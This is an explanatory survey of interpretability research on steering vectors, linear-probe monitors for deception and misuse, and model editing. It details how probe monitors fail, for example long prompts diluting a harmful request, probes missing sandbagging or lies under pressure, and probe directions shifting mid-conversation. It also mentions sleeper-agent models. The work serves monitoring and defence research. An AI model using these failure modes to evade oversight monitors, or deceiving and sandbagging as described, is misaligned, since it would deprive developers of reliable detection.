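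Straight vectors work well when the differences agree, the two groups of states are far apart, and the required change is small. For Braun's six most steerable behaviours, steering raised m by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on how he made the pairs, and moved 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions the wrong way. Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced the method, found meaningful effects on seven behaviours in two Llama 2 models, and steering at a strength of 1 lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by only a few percentage points. A short straight step also approximates a curve well. The midpoint of the line between neighbouring days on the circle is only 0.10 inside the circle, compared with 0.78 for days three steps apart.

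### Tests to run before relying on a vector

Most of these failures are cheap to detect. Someone who wants to use a steering vector can run the following checks:

- Make one vector from each half of the contrast pairs and compare them. A low cosine means that the sample is too small or too mixed.
- Check how well the vector separates pairs that played no part in making it. Good separation on the original pairs can be an artefact of having so many dimensions.
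- Measure the change from the unsteered model for each test input, and report the share that moves the wrong way as well as the average. A random vector of the same length gives a baseline for both.
- Try several strengths, including negative ones. Braun used seven, from −1.5 to 1.5. The effect should grow steadily and reverse when the sign does.
- Remove the sharpest directions and see whether the results improve. Azizi and colleagues needed less than two minutes per layer on one graphics processor.
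- Let the model write freely in response to prompts unlike the examples, and test some unrelated skills. Tan and colleagues found weaker effects when they added new instructions to the prompts, and strong vectors can make the text worse.
- For a quantity or a cycle, check the values between the end points and anything that should stay fixed, such as the spread in the experiment by Sarfati and colleagues.
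- Ask for the behaviour in the prompt and compare the results. If a plain instruction works as well on the same inputs, there is little reason to use the vector.

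## What can a linear probe miss when it is used as a monitor?

Unlike a steering vector, a probe reads a model's hidden states without changing them. Developers can therefore run a probe while people use the model and raise an alarm when the probe detects, for example, a lie or a request for help with a cyber attack. This takes little extra compute because the model computes the hidden states anyway. But the probe has to work in every situation where it is used as a monitor, including ones its training data did not cover.

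### From a probe to an alarm

To build a monitor, a developer collects texts with and without the property, records the model's hidden states and trains a probe w on the labels. A text has many tokens, so a simple monitor averages over them:

score = mean of (w · hⱼ) + c,

where hⱼ is the state at token j. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

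The right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on how rare the cases are. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that their probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the monitor would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If one response in 100 were deceptive, about half of the alarms would be real.

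In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for a monitor of cyber attack requests by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For a deception probe, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can have a high AUC and still be useless as a monitor. If 2% of honest responses score higher than every deceptive response and the other 98% score lower, the AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses would catch no deception.

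### Reading a fact that the model does not state

Hernandez and colleagues used their linear maps to look for facts that a model encodes but does not output. Their attribute lens applies the map for a relation to a hidden state and decodes the result into a ranked list of tokens. For example, in "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports yields "basketball" and a lens for universities yields "Princeton", although the prompt mentions neither.

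They tested the lens on GPT-J with prompts designed to make the model state a falsehood. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. Others stated it once and added "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that the model got right when the prompt didn't include the falsehood. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is "England" in this example.

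| Prompt | True answer ranked first: output | Ranked first: lens | In the top three: output | In the top three: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The state at "England" often still points to London when the model is about to write "Oslo". But the lens ranked another answer first for roughly 40% of the prompts, and because every prompt contained text meant to mislead the model, the test can't measure how often the lens would raise a false alarm. The lens also needs a good linear map for the relation. The maps for a company's chief executive almost never match GPT-J's answer, so the lens would usually show the wrong name even if the model had stored the right one.

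### Reading who lives where

The attribute lens can't read links that hold only in one text, such as the link between Alice and Laos, but the propositional probes of Feng and colleagues can. These probes combine two kinds of reading in the language model Tulu 2.

First, a separate linear probe for each type of word (names, countries, occupations and foods) checks every token. Each probe has one vector for each possible value and picks the value whose vector has the largest dot product with that token's hidden state, or none if all the products fall below a threshold. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the probes find two names and two countries.

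The second step uses the tags that bind entities to their attributes. The researchers located 50 dimensions, out of the model's 5,120, that carry these tags, using second derivatives to measure how changes to a person's state and an attribute's state jointly affect the answer. They then assigned each attribute to the person whose state was most similar to the attribute's state in those dimensions. If "Laos" has a similarity of 5 with "Alice" and −2 with "Bob", the output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

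Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Each text contained six facts about two people. They compared the probes with the model's own answers to direct questions. The table shows the share of texts for which all six facts were right, followed by the average overlap between the true and predicted lists of facts. Overlap is the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

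| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Templates, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Stories, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

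Instructing the model to answer the opposite made its answers much less accurate but barely affected the probes, which is good evidence that the model still represents the text correctly. The second step, which matches each attribute to its owner, also matters. With 50 random dimensions in place of the right ones, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33, about what the probes would score if they found every attribute but guessed its owner.

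The probes are still weak monitors. They get at least one fact wrong in 45% of the stories, so an alarm that sounds whenever they disagree with the model's answers would often sound when those answers were correct. They also need a complete list of possible values in advance. With three people, the similarities do not clearly separate the second from the third. The probes can also make the same mistakes as the model. When a text described a female chief executive, they were less likely than the model's answers to follow the gender stereotype, but they still sometimes did.

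### Probes for lies

Most deception monitors look for one general direction because nobody can list every statement a model might lie about. In an early example, Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models it had trained to switch to dangerous behaviour when a trigger appeared. Probes built from the contrast between answering "yes" and "no" to a generic question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", achieved an AUC above 0.99. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests that included deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations, but they judged their probes insufficient as a robust defence.

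Later results are much more mixed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the same training method to Gemma 2 9B. The model reads the same true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model was given. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe detects the intention rather than whether the statement is true.

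They tested this generic probe on ten datasets of the model's own responses. They also trained probes on instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or lying under pressure, and recorded which of these did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Generic probe (AUC) | Best specialised probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Game in which the model is told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
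| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The specialised scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each winning probe using the same data on which they report its score. The best single probe averaged only 0.721 across all ten datasets. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and training facts each explained less than 3%.

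Yet probes trained on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Honest and deceptive responses are therefore linearly separable in the hidden states for almost every dataset, but the generic probe often fails to separate them.

### A monitor in a public product

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse, and the experiments of Kramár and colleagues informed their design. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on long prompts and on conversations with several turns. The long prompts consisted mostly of computer code and ran to as many as a million tokens. These are some of the results, with false alarms before misses:

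| Method | Short prompts | Long prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% / 13.69% | 0.5% / 99.13% | 8.20% / 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% / 11.37% | 13.55% / 1.73% | 75.41% / 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% / 9.98% | 0.0% / 87.88% | 3.28% / 35.91% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% / 8.58% | 1.23% / 3.03% | 11.48% / 26.25% |
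| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% / 8.58% | 0.7% / 6.06% | 19.67% / 13.51% |

The false alarms in the last column come from harmless conversations about security, written to resemble attacks.

Averaging explains most of the linear probe's collapse on long prompts. Suppose a request has 20 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost −1, even though the request's tokens still score 10. Taking the highest moving average of the scores fixes this, but a long prompt also gives harmless passages many chances to score high.

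Making the probe non-linear did not solve the problem by itself. An attention probe, which is non-linear and learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Misses fell to 3% when the probe scored short windows separately and kept the highest score. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues got slightly better results by sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending it every case, although the error bars were wide.

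### Information that is not linearly accessible

A linear probe can fail because no single direction separates the cases, as with the exclusive-or of two facts. Training a non-linear probe on the same states and labels tests for this. If it does much better on new examples, the information is there in a form the linear probe can't detect. A flexible probe can also succeed by fitting noise (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so it should also be trained on shuffled labels for comparison. A linear probe may also work better with different labels, as in Othello, where "mine" and "yours" worked much better than "black" and "white".

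If both probes fail, the model may not have worked out the answer at that layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth probes transfer much less well when judging a statement takes even a few steps of computation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains new probes on statements increasingly unlike familiar text and concludes that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to it. If so, finding a better direction would not be enough.

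### A direction that shifts with context

A probe can work at the start of a conversation and give the opposite answer later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They measured its success by the margin,

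margin = sum of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer].

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores are swapped, it contributes −3, and the probe is wrong by a wide margin.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples made the probe's margin negative. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day prompts to its training data. They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it praises the power of chakras and calls itself a god. The retrained probe still classified general science questions correctly throughout, but its margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. In a conversation where the model argued both sides of whether it is conscious,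 the margin swung back and forth as the model switched roles.

A developer who checked this probe on well-known facts in the middle of the conversation would therefore find nothing wrong. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 99% to 95% on general questions. So the probe may have been tracking what was true within the role, and comparing the probe's readings with the model's answers would not have revealed a conflict.

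The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and small in the 4-billion-parameter one. Stories clearly marked as fiction had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, and the right answers to some questions about consciousness are debatable, though this is less of a problem for the chakra questions.

To detect a shift in the direction that encodes a piece of information, developers need labelled examples from the kind of situation they monitor, including late turns and the topic under discussion. If the old probe fails on these examples but a newly trained one succeeds, the information is still encoded linearly, but in a different direction. The subspace that Dai and colleagues propose for monitoring which attribute belongs to which entity has the same problem, because its position varies between contexts.

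*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. Its linear probes transferred well across five types of truth and most honesty benchmarks, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies (telling users what they want to hear) and on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectations. Training on more varied data may help, and restricting the probe to the main directions in which the model's states differ between roles may also help. This restriction improved transfer between datasets in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

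### A probe that reads something else

A probe can score perfectly by picking up something that merely accompanies the target property in its training data. *Rift* (2026) trains each probe on honest and false answers to 12 questions in one subject (geography, science or history), using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every probe had an AUC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so the probes may have detected the template rather than a general signal for lying, as *Rift* acknowledges.

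The failures of other probes suggest similar shortcuts. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play, and some truth probes misjudged the negations of statements from their own training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* points out that the probes that failed on negations were non-linear, so a more flexible probe doesn't remove the problem. The AUC of 0.374 for lies under pressure is worse than guessing because the generic probe tended to give honest responses higher deception scores than lies.

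A probe can be tested for shortcuts by separating the property from whatever usually accompanies it. For a deception probe, the test cases would include honest answers that follow the deceptive template, lies that follow an ordinary prompt, and harmless fiction. If the score varies with the template or the style instead of with deception, the probe is detecting the wrong property. Testing on new topics in the old format can't reveal this, because the template and the deception still occur together.

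### Information that the model does not use

A probe can also read a property that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, like the board state in the smallest Othello model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which a model picks the wrong value from a prompt with competing variables. A linear probe on the last layer still found the right value in 73.9% of these cases, about 37 times the chance rate. A monitor that treats any mismatch between internal knowledge and output as a lie would flag all the cases where the probe succeeded, although the model may have failed to use the information. The attribute lens has the same limitation, since a model that repeats "Oslo" because it was prompted to is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

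Intervening on a model can test whether it uses a property that a probe decodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. It ranks the features by how closely they match the probe's direction and by how strongly they affect the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the probe ranking changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

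A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that in image models that count objects, replacing certain tokens in the middle layers changes the answer, although probes recover little about the count from them. Probes can recover the count from tokens in the last layer, but replacing those tokens has little effect on the answer.

A monitor can still be useful if it detects a property the model doesn't use, as long as that property reliably occurs with the behaviour. But the model's computation doesn't guarantee that the two will keep occurring together, so developers would have to check again after each round of training.

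### What silence is worth

How reassuring the absence of an alarm is depends on how often the probe detects the state when it is present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a text contains the state, and the probe has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the probe catches 95% of real cases, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance from 10% to 0.6%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls to 8%. The averaged linear probe catches less than 1% of real cases on long prompts, so the chance stays at 10%.

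Developers usually know the detection rate only for the examples they tested. All four failures can lower that rate in new situations without changing the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that has stopped working can look the same as one with nothing to detect.

*Before the Choice* (2026) shows how to check for this. The study used a probe to look for signs that a model represents the consequences of an option it does not choose, and found none. But the probe also could not reliably identify labels written in the prompt, which is an easier task, so the first result was not evidence about what the model represents. Simpler linear probes could read the model's choice almost perfectly from its activations, so at least some information in them was readable. For a deception monitor, the equivalent check is to include known lies of the relevant kind, in prompts of realistic length and format, and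 count how many the monitor flags.

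## What does the geometry of facts mean for editing them?

Some facts a language model learns go out of date, and retraining it to correct a few of them is expensive. Model editing changes some of the model's weights so that it outputs a different fact, ideally without affecting the other facts it has learned. The best-known methods treat part of a layer as a linear memory. This assumption is about a weight matrix and is separate from the question of whether a linear map can read a relation from hidden states.

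### A layer as a memory

The multilayer perceptron in each layer has two matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns a token's hidden state into a longer vector, k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes that W works as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies a subject and Wk is a value that contains facts about it. The paper's method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W to give one key a new value.

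Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. Suppose W is the best linear fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². It then satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, with C = KKᵀ.

ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that keeps this error as small as possible but sends the new key k\* exactly to the new value v\*. The standard method for minimising with a constraint gives

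W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ,

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and so

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The condition W′k\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any other key k, the output shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

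An edit disturbs other subjects more if the new value is far from the old one, or if those subjects' keys overlap with the edited subject's key.

For example, suppose the memory holds the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W is the identity matrix, so each value equals its key. Then C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We want to change the value of the key k\* = (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 2). C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), and dividing it by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 10/9 gives (0.1, 0.9). The value has to move by (0, 1), so the first row of W stays (1, 0) and we add (0.1, 0.9) to the second, which becomes (0.1, 1.9). The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 2). It also sends (3, 0) to (3, 0.3) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.9), for a total squared error of 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9. If we ignored C and used the direction of the key itself, we would add (0.5, 0.5) to the second row instead. The errors would then be 1.5 and 0.5, for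 a total squared error of 2.5. Using C moves the change away from directions that the existing keys use heavily, and there is more room to do this with real keys, which have thousands of dimensions.

To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. They obtain k\* by averaging the key at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts. They then use gradient descent to search for v\*, an output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".

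ROME doesn't require a linear map from subjects to objects. A non-linear function produces the key, and the search for v\* runs through all the later layers, whatever they compute. ROME could therefore change who a model says a person's father is, even if the model's hidden states have no good linear map for fathers. It also changes the weights permanently, whereas the edits that Hernandez and colleagues made with LREs changed a hidden state during a single run.

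When ROME was used to insert 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, the new answer became more likely than the true one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more likely 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning, this figure fell to 10.3%. This test is fairly easy because it compares only two answers. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) finds that under an evaluation closer to real use, ROME's success rate falls from 96% on the usual tests to 74% for one set of questions, and from 96% to 59% for another.

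### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's embeddings until the model lost the answer, then restored the original states a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In the middle of the sentence, the largest effects came from the MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token, so it seemed natural to edit the weights there.

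*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing suggested that many were stored outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but edits within that range still worked. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's editing success, the tracing results alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

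These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But the result also held for paraphrases, neighbouring subjects and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried four different tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

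Tracing shows where the hidden states carry a fact, which need not be the best place to change it. One suggested explanation is that a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others add. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited weights.

### What an edit does not reach

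A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Judging from the formula, this is because the edit has its full effect only on keys like the one for "Space Needle", and a question that starts from a city produces a different key.

Ordinary training has the same problem, which researchers call the reversal curse: a model that learns "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, which usually explains the curse by noting that next-word prediction teaches a model to produce B given A but not A given B. The paper also cites evidence that models that fail an open question can succeed when the answer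 is listed in a multiple-choice question. In those cases, the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it when given B.

Editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league, but his birthplace stays the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences. The right consequence depends on the relation, since a new club replaces the old one but a new sibling is added to any existing siblings.

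In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 839 edits from this benchmark to test editing methods in Llama 3 8B. One was AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that restricts the change to directions that a sample of existing keys doesn't use. AlphaEdit succeeded on 99% of the edits, but its three scores for updating related facts were between 43% and 63%, and its two scores for preserving other facts were 56% and 41%. The researchers also had each method edit related facts directly, which made the test easier. In GPT-J, they found that edits damaged facts more often when the keys of those facts were closer to the edited key, as we would expect from ROME's formula. Related facts updated best at moderate closeness. Updating related facts therefore conflicts with preserving others, because the overlap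 that helps an edit spread can also spread it to the wrong facts.

### Two steps from one edit

Multi-step questions are a stricter test of whether a model can use a new fact. Suppose a model learns that the fictional Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. To answer a question about who leads her country, the model has to recall that her country is Japan and then recall Japan's leader. Models can often do this if they write out the intermediate step, but the tests here ask for the answer immediately. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success for edits in several older models but much lower accuracy on multi-step questions, with a larger gap in smaller models.

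*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) looked for the cause in three newer models. Fine-tuning taught the models the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and before editing they knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step. Yet they correctly answered only 30% of the 213 two-step questions that started from an edited fact.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
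| No edit, same questions about the original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE (fine-tuning with practice questions) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| LEGIBLE (Shi's method) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

After fine-tuning, the model said "Japan" when asked directly, but in most of the two-step questions its hidden state still resembled the old country, which may explain what went wrong. Shi took the state at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of" and compared it with the unedited model's states when it reads the name of the old or the new country. In layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the state was closer to the new country for 23% of the questions before the edit and for only 38% after fine-tuning.

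Replacing the state with the one for the new country raised accuracy in Qwen2.5 from between 0.21 and 0.28 to about 0.55 on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions. The second step was therefore mostly intact. LEGIBLE adds this requirement to fine-tuning by penalising

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the state after a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" and e is the unedited model's state after "This is about Japan". It also penalises changes to the same phrase for other people.

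Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of target. It fell to 0.22 or 0.23 when Shi replaced e with the output vector for "Japan", the direction that makes the model say the word. So the vector that makes a model output an answer can be useless as an input to its next step. Models used facts edited by LEGIBLE better than their original facts, which Shi attributes to the same weakness in how they recall the original facts. LEGIBLE trains on phrases like those in the questions, but it worked equally well on the 75% of questions whose wording it had not used.

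AlphaEdit's results are consistent with the model storing facts in a memory with keys. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered 46% to 53% of the two-step questions correctly, far more than fine-tuned models, because AlphaEdit writes the fact into the early layers at the subject's name. But they answered only 2% to 12% correctly when the question only described the subject of the edited fact, as in "the country of the author of this book". The subject's name doesn't appear in these questions, so the model may never produce the key that retrieves the new value.

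More varied training text can also help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) finds that models apply new facts to other questions better when they learn those facts from background stories than from isolated statements.

### Relations that work in both directions

Kim and colleagues propose that consistent edits require a certain kind of representation. In a bilinear representation, each relation r has a matrix M that gives every pair of entities a score:

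score(s, r, o) = sᵀMo.

The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is not. Here s and o are hidden states at the ends of the two names, in the same layer. Because

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs,

the transpose of M represents the inverse relation. For example, let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let the first row of the matrix for "husband" be (0, 1) and the second (0, 0). The score for "Ann's husband is Bob" is then 1, and the score for "Bob's husband is Ann" is 0. Transposing the matrix swaps the two scores, as it should for "wife". Multiplying matrices combines relations, so the matrices for "mother" and "husband" together should give "father".

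To test this, the researchers trained transformers with 206 million parameters on 1,000 made-up families of ten people. For half of the families, they left out of the training text every fact about who someone's father or mother was. A model could infer these facts from others, such as who someone's sons were, if it had learned from the complete families how one relation implies another.

All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but some never learned to infer the missing ones. The models differed in their random starting points and in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The models with little weight decay all failed to infer the missing facts. Some with more weight decay inferred them with near-perfect accuracy, but others still failed.

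In a model that succeeded, a bilinear probe identified the right relative more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with 33% for guessing within the family. The transposes of its matrices also worked as inverse relations, and their products worked as combined relations. In a model that failed, none of the probes found a consistent structure. LREs and fixed offsets did little better than guessing in either model, except for offsets for husbands and wives.

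This doesn't show that the relations are non-linear in the broader sense. For a fixed relation, sᵀMo is the dot product of Mᵀs and o, so the probe applies a linear map to the subject and then picks the entity that matches best. The probe differs from an LRE in what it maps to and how the researchers fitted it. They fitted M to all pairs among 1,250 people, whereas the LREs used Jacobians at ten subjects per relation. Using more subjects didn't help the LREs, but Valer and colleagues found that Jacobians can miss a relation that a trained probe recovers almost perfectly.

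The researchers then changed one woman's husband at a time by fine-tuning a single layer's perceptron. Nearly all the edits succeeded, whether or not the model could infer reverse facts. In models that could, the change usually spread to the new husband's wife and the children's father, but in the others it almost never did. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe explained 94% of the variation in how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). Here too, edits worked best in different layers (1 to 4) from those where the bilinear structure was clearest (6 to 9).

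The correlation is less informative than it looks because the models fall into two groups, and any other difference between the groups would also correlate with both measures. Models that have learned the rules of a family might be better at everything that depends on those rules. The study also didn't test whether changing the bilinear structure directly stops edits from spreading.

Kim and colleagues' work is useful for understanding pretrained models because it shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can avoid the reversal curse, and that the same editing method can work consistently in one model and fail in another. But they haven't shown that large pretrained models have bilinear structure, and they think one geometry is unlikely to cover all of a model's knowledge. The families in their data are also far more regular than ordinary text. Everyone with a sibling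 has exactly one, of the other sex, which is why the transpose of "brother" could be "sister". The researchers also didn't use ROME, so their results don't show how a rank-one edit would behave in a model with bilinear structure.

### When an edit distorts a circle

An edit can also damage existing structure. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three different cyclic orders. The relations linked each entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in each direction. The model learned these relations well, and plots of its hidden states showed rings with the entities in the right order.

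The researchers then used ROME to replace one correct neighbour with a wrong one and compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after. If D₀ contains the original distances and D the new ones, their measure of distortion is

R = ‖D − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The further the new answer was from the old one on the ring, the worse the damage. These are the results for relations in the cyclic order that the method was supposed to protect:

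| Steps between old and new answer | Loss of recall (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.28 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering and argue that it explains why editing harms a model's other abilities. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across such edits, distortion and loss of accuracy were closely correlated (r² = 0.905).

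Part of the pattern may have another explanation, based on the ROME formula. Every other output shifts in proportion to v\* − Wk\*, so if a more distant answer requires a larger change of value, it will disturb everything more, even without a ring. R can't separate the two explanations, because it also rises if all distances grow equally and the ring keeps its shape. The plots do show rings losing their order, but an edit that was too large could cause both that and the lost accuracy. The researchers consider their evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved it.

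They found a similar pattern for months in Llama 3 8B. Using MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once, they made 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. Larger shifts distorted the circle of months more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test further. The test is severe because the edits contradict arithmetic for every month of the year. The model's reasoning may also not depend on the circle, since Feucht and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B solves such month problems by adding ordinary numbers, not by rotating the circle.

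### Are linear relations easier to edit?

No published study appears to have directly tested how a relation's linearity affects editing its facts. A good test would apply the same editing method to facts from each of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues studied, which range from almost perfectly linear to not linear at all. It would have to compare relations that appear about equally often in the training data and have similar numbers of possible answers, since both factors are related to linearity.

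Linearity probably makes little difference to whether an edit works on the edited statement itself. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer after passing through all the later layers, and its success rate on GPT-J was so high that linearity could have improved it only slightly.

The geometry of facts could matter more for whether edits carry over to related questions. If later layers read a subject's attributes through general maps, changing an attribute in the subject's state should affect every question that uses the same map. AlphaEdit's relatively good results on two-step questions are consistent with this, but Shi didn't measure how linear the relations were.

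The closest evidence, from Kim and colleagues, is discouraging. A few models that failed to infer reverse facts had accurate LREs for some relations, while the models that succeeded did not. Edits hardly spread in the models that failed, so a good linear map from subject to object doesn't seem to be enough for consistent editing. However, these were small models trained on eight family relations, and the researchers didn't compare edits to relations with good LREs against edits to relations without them.
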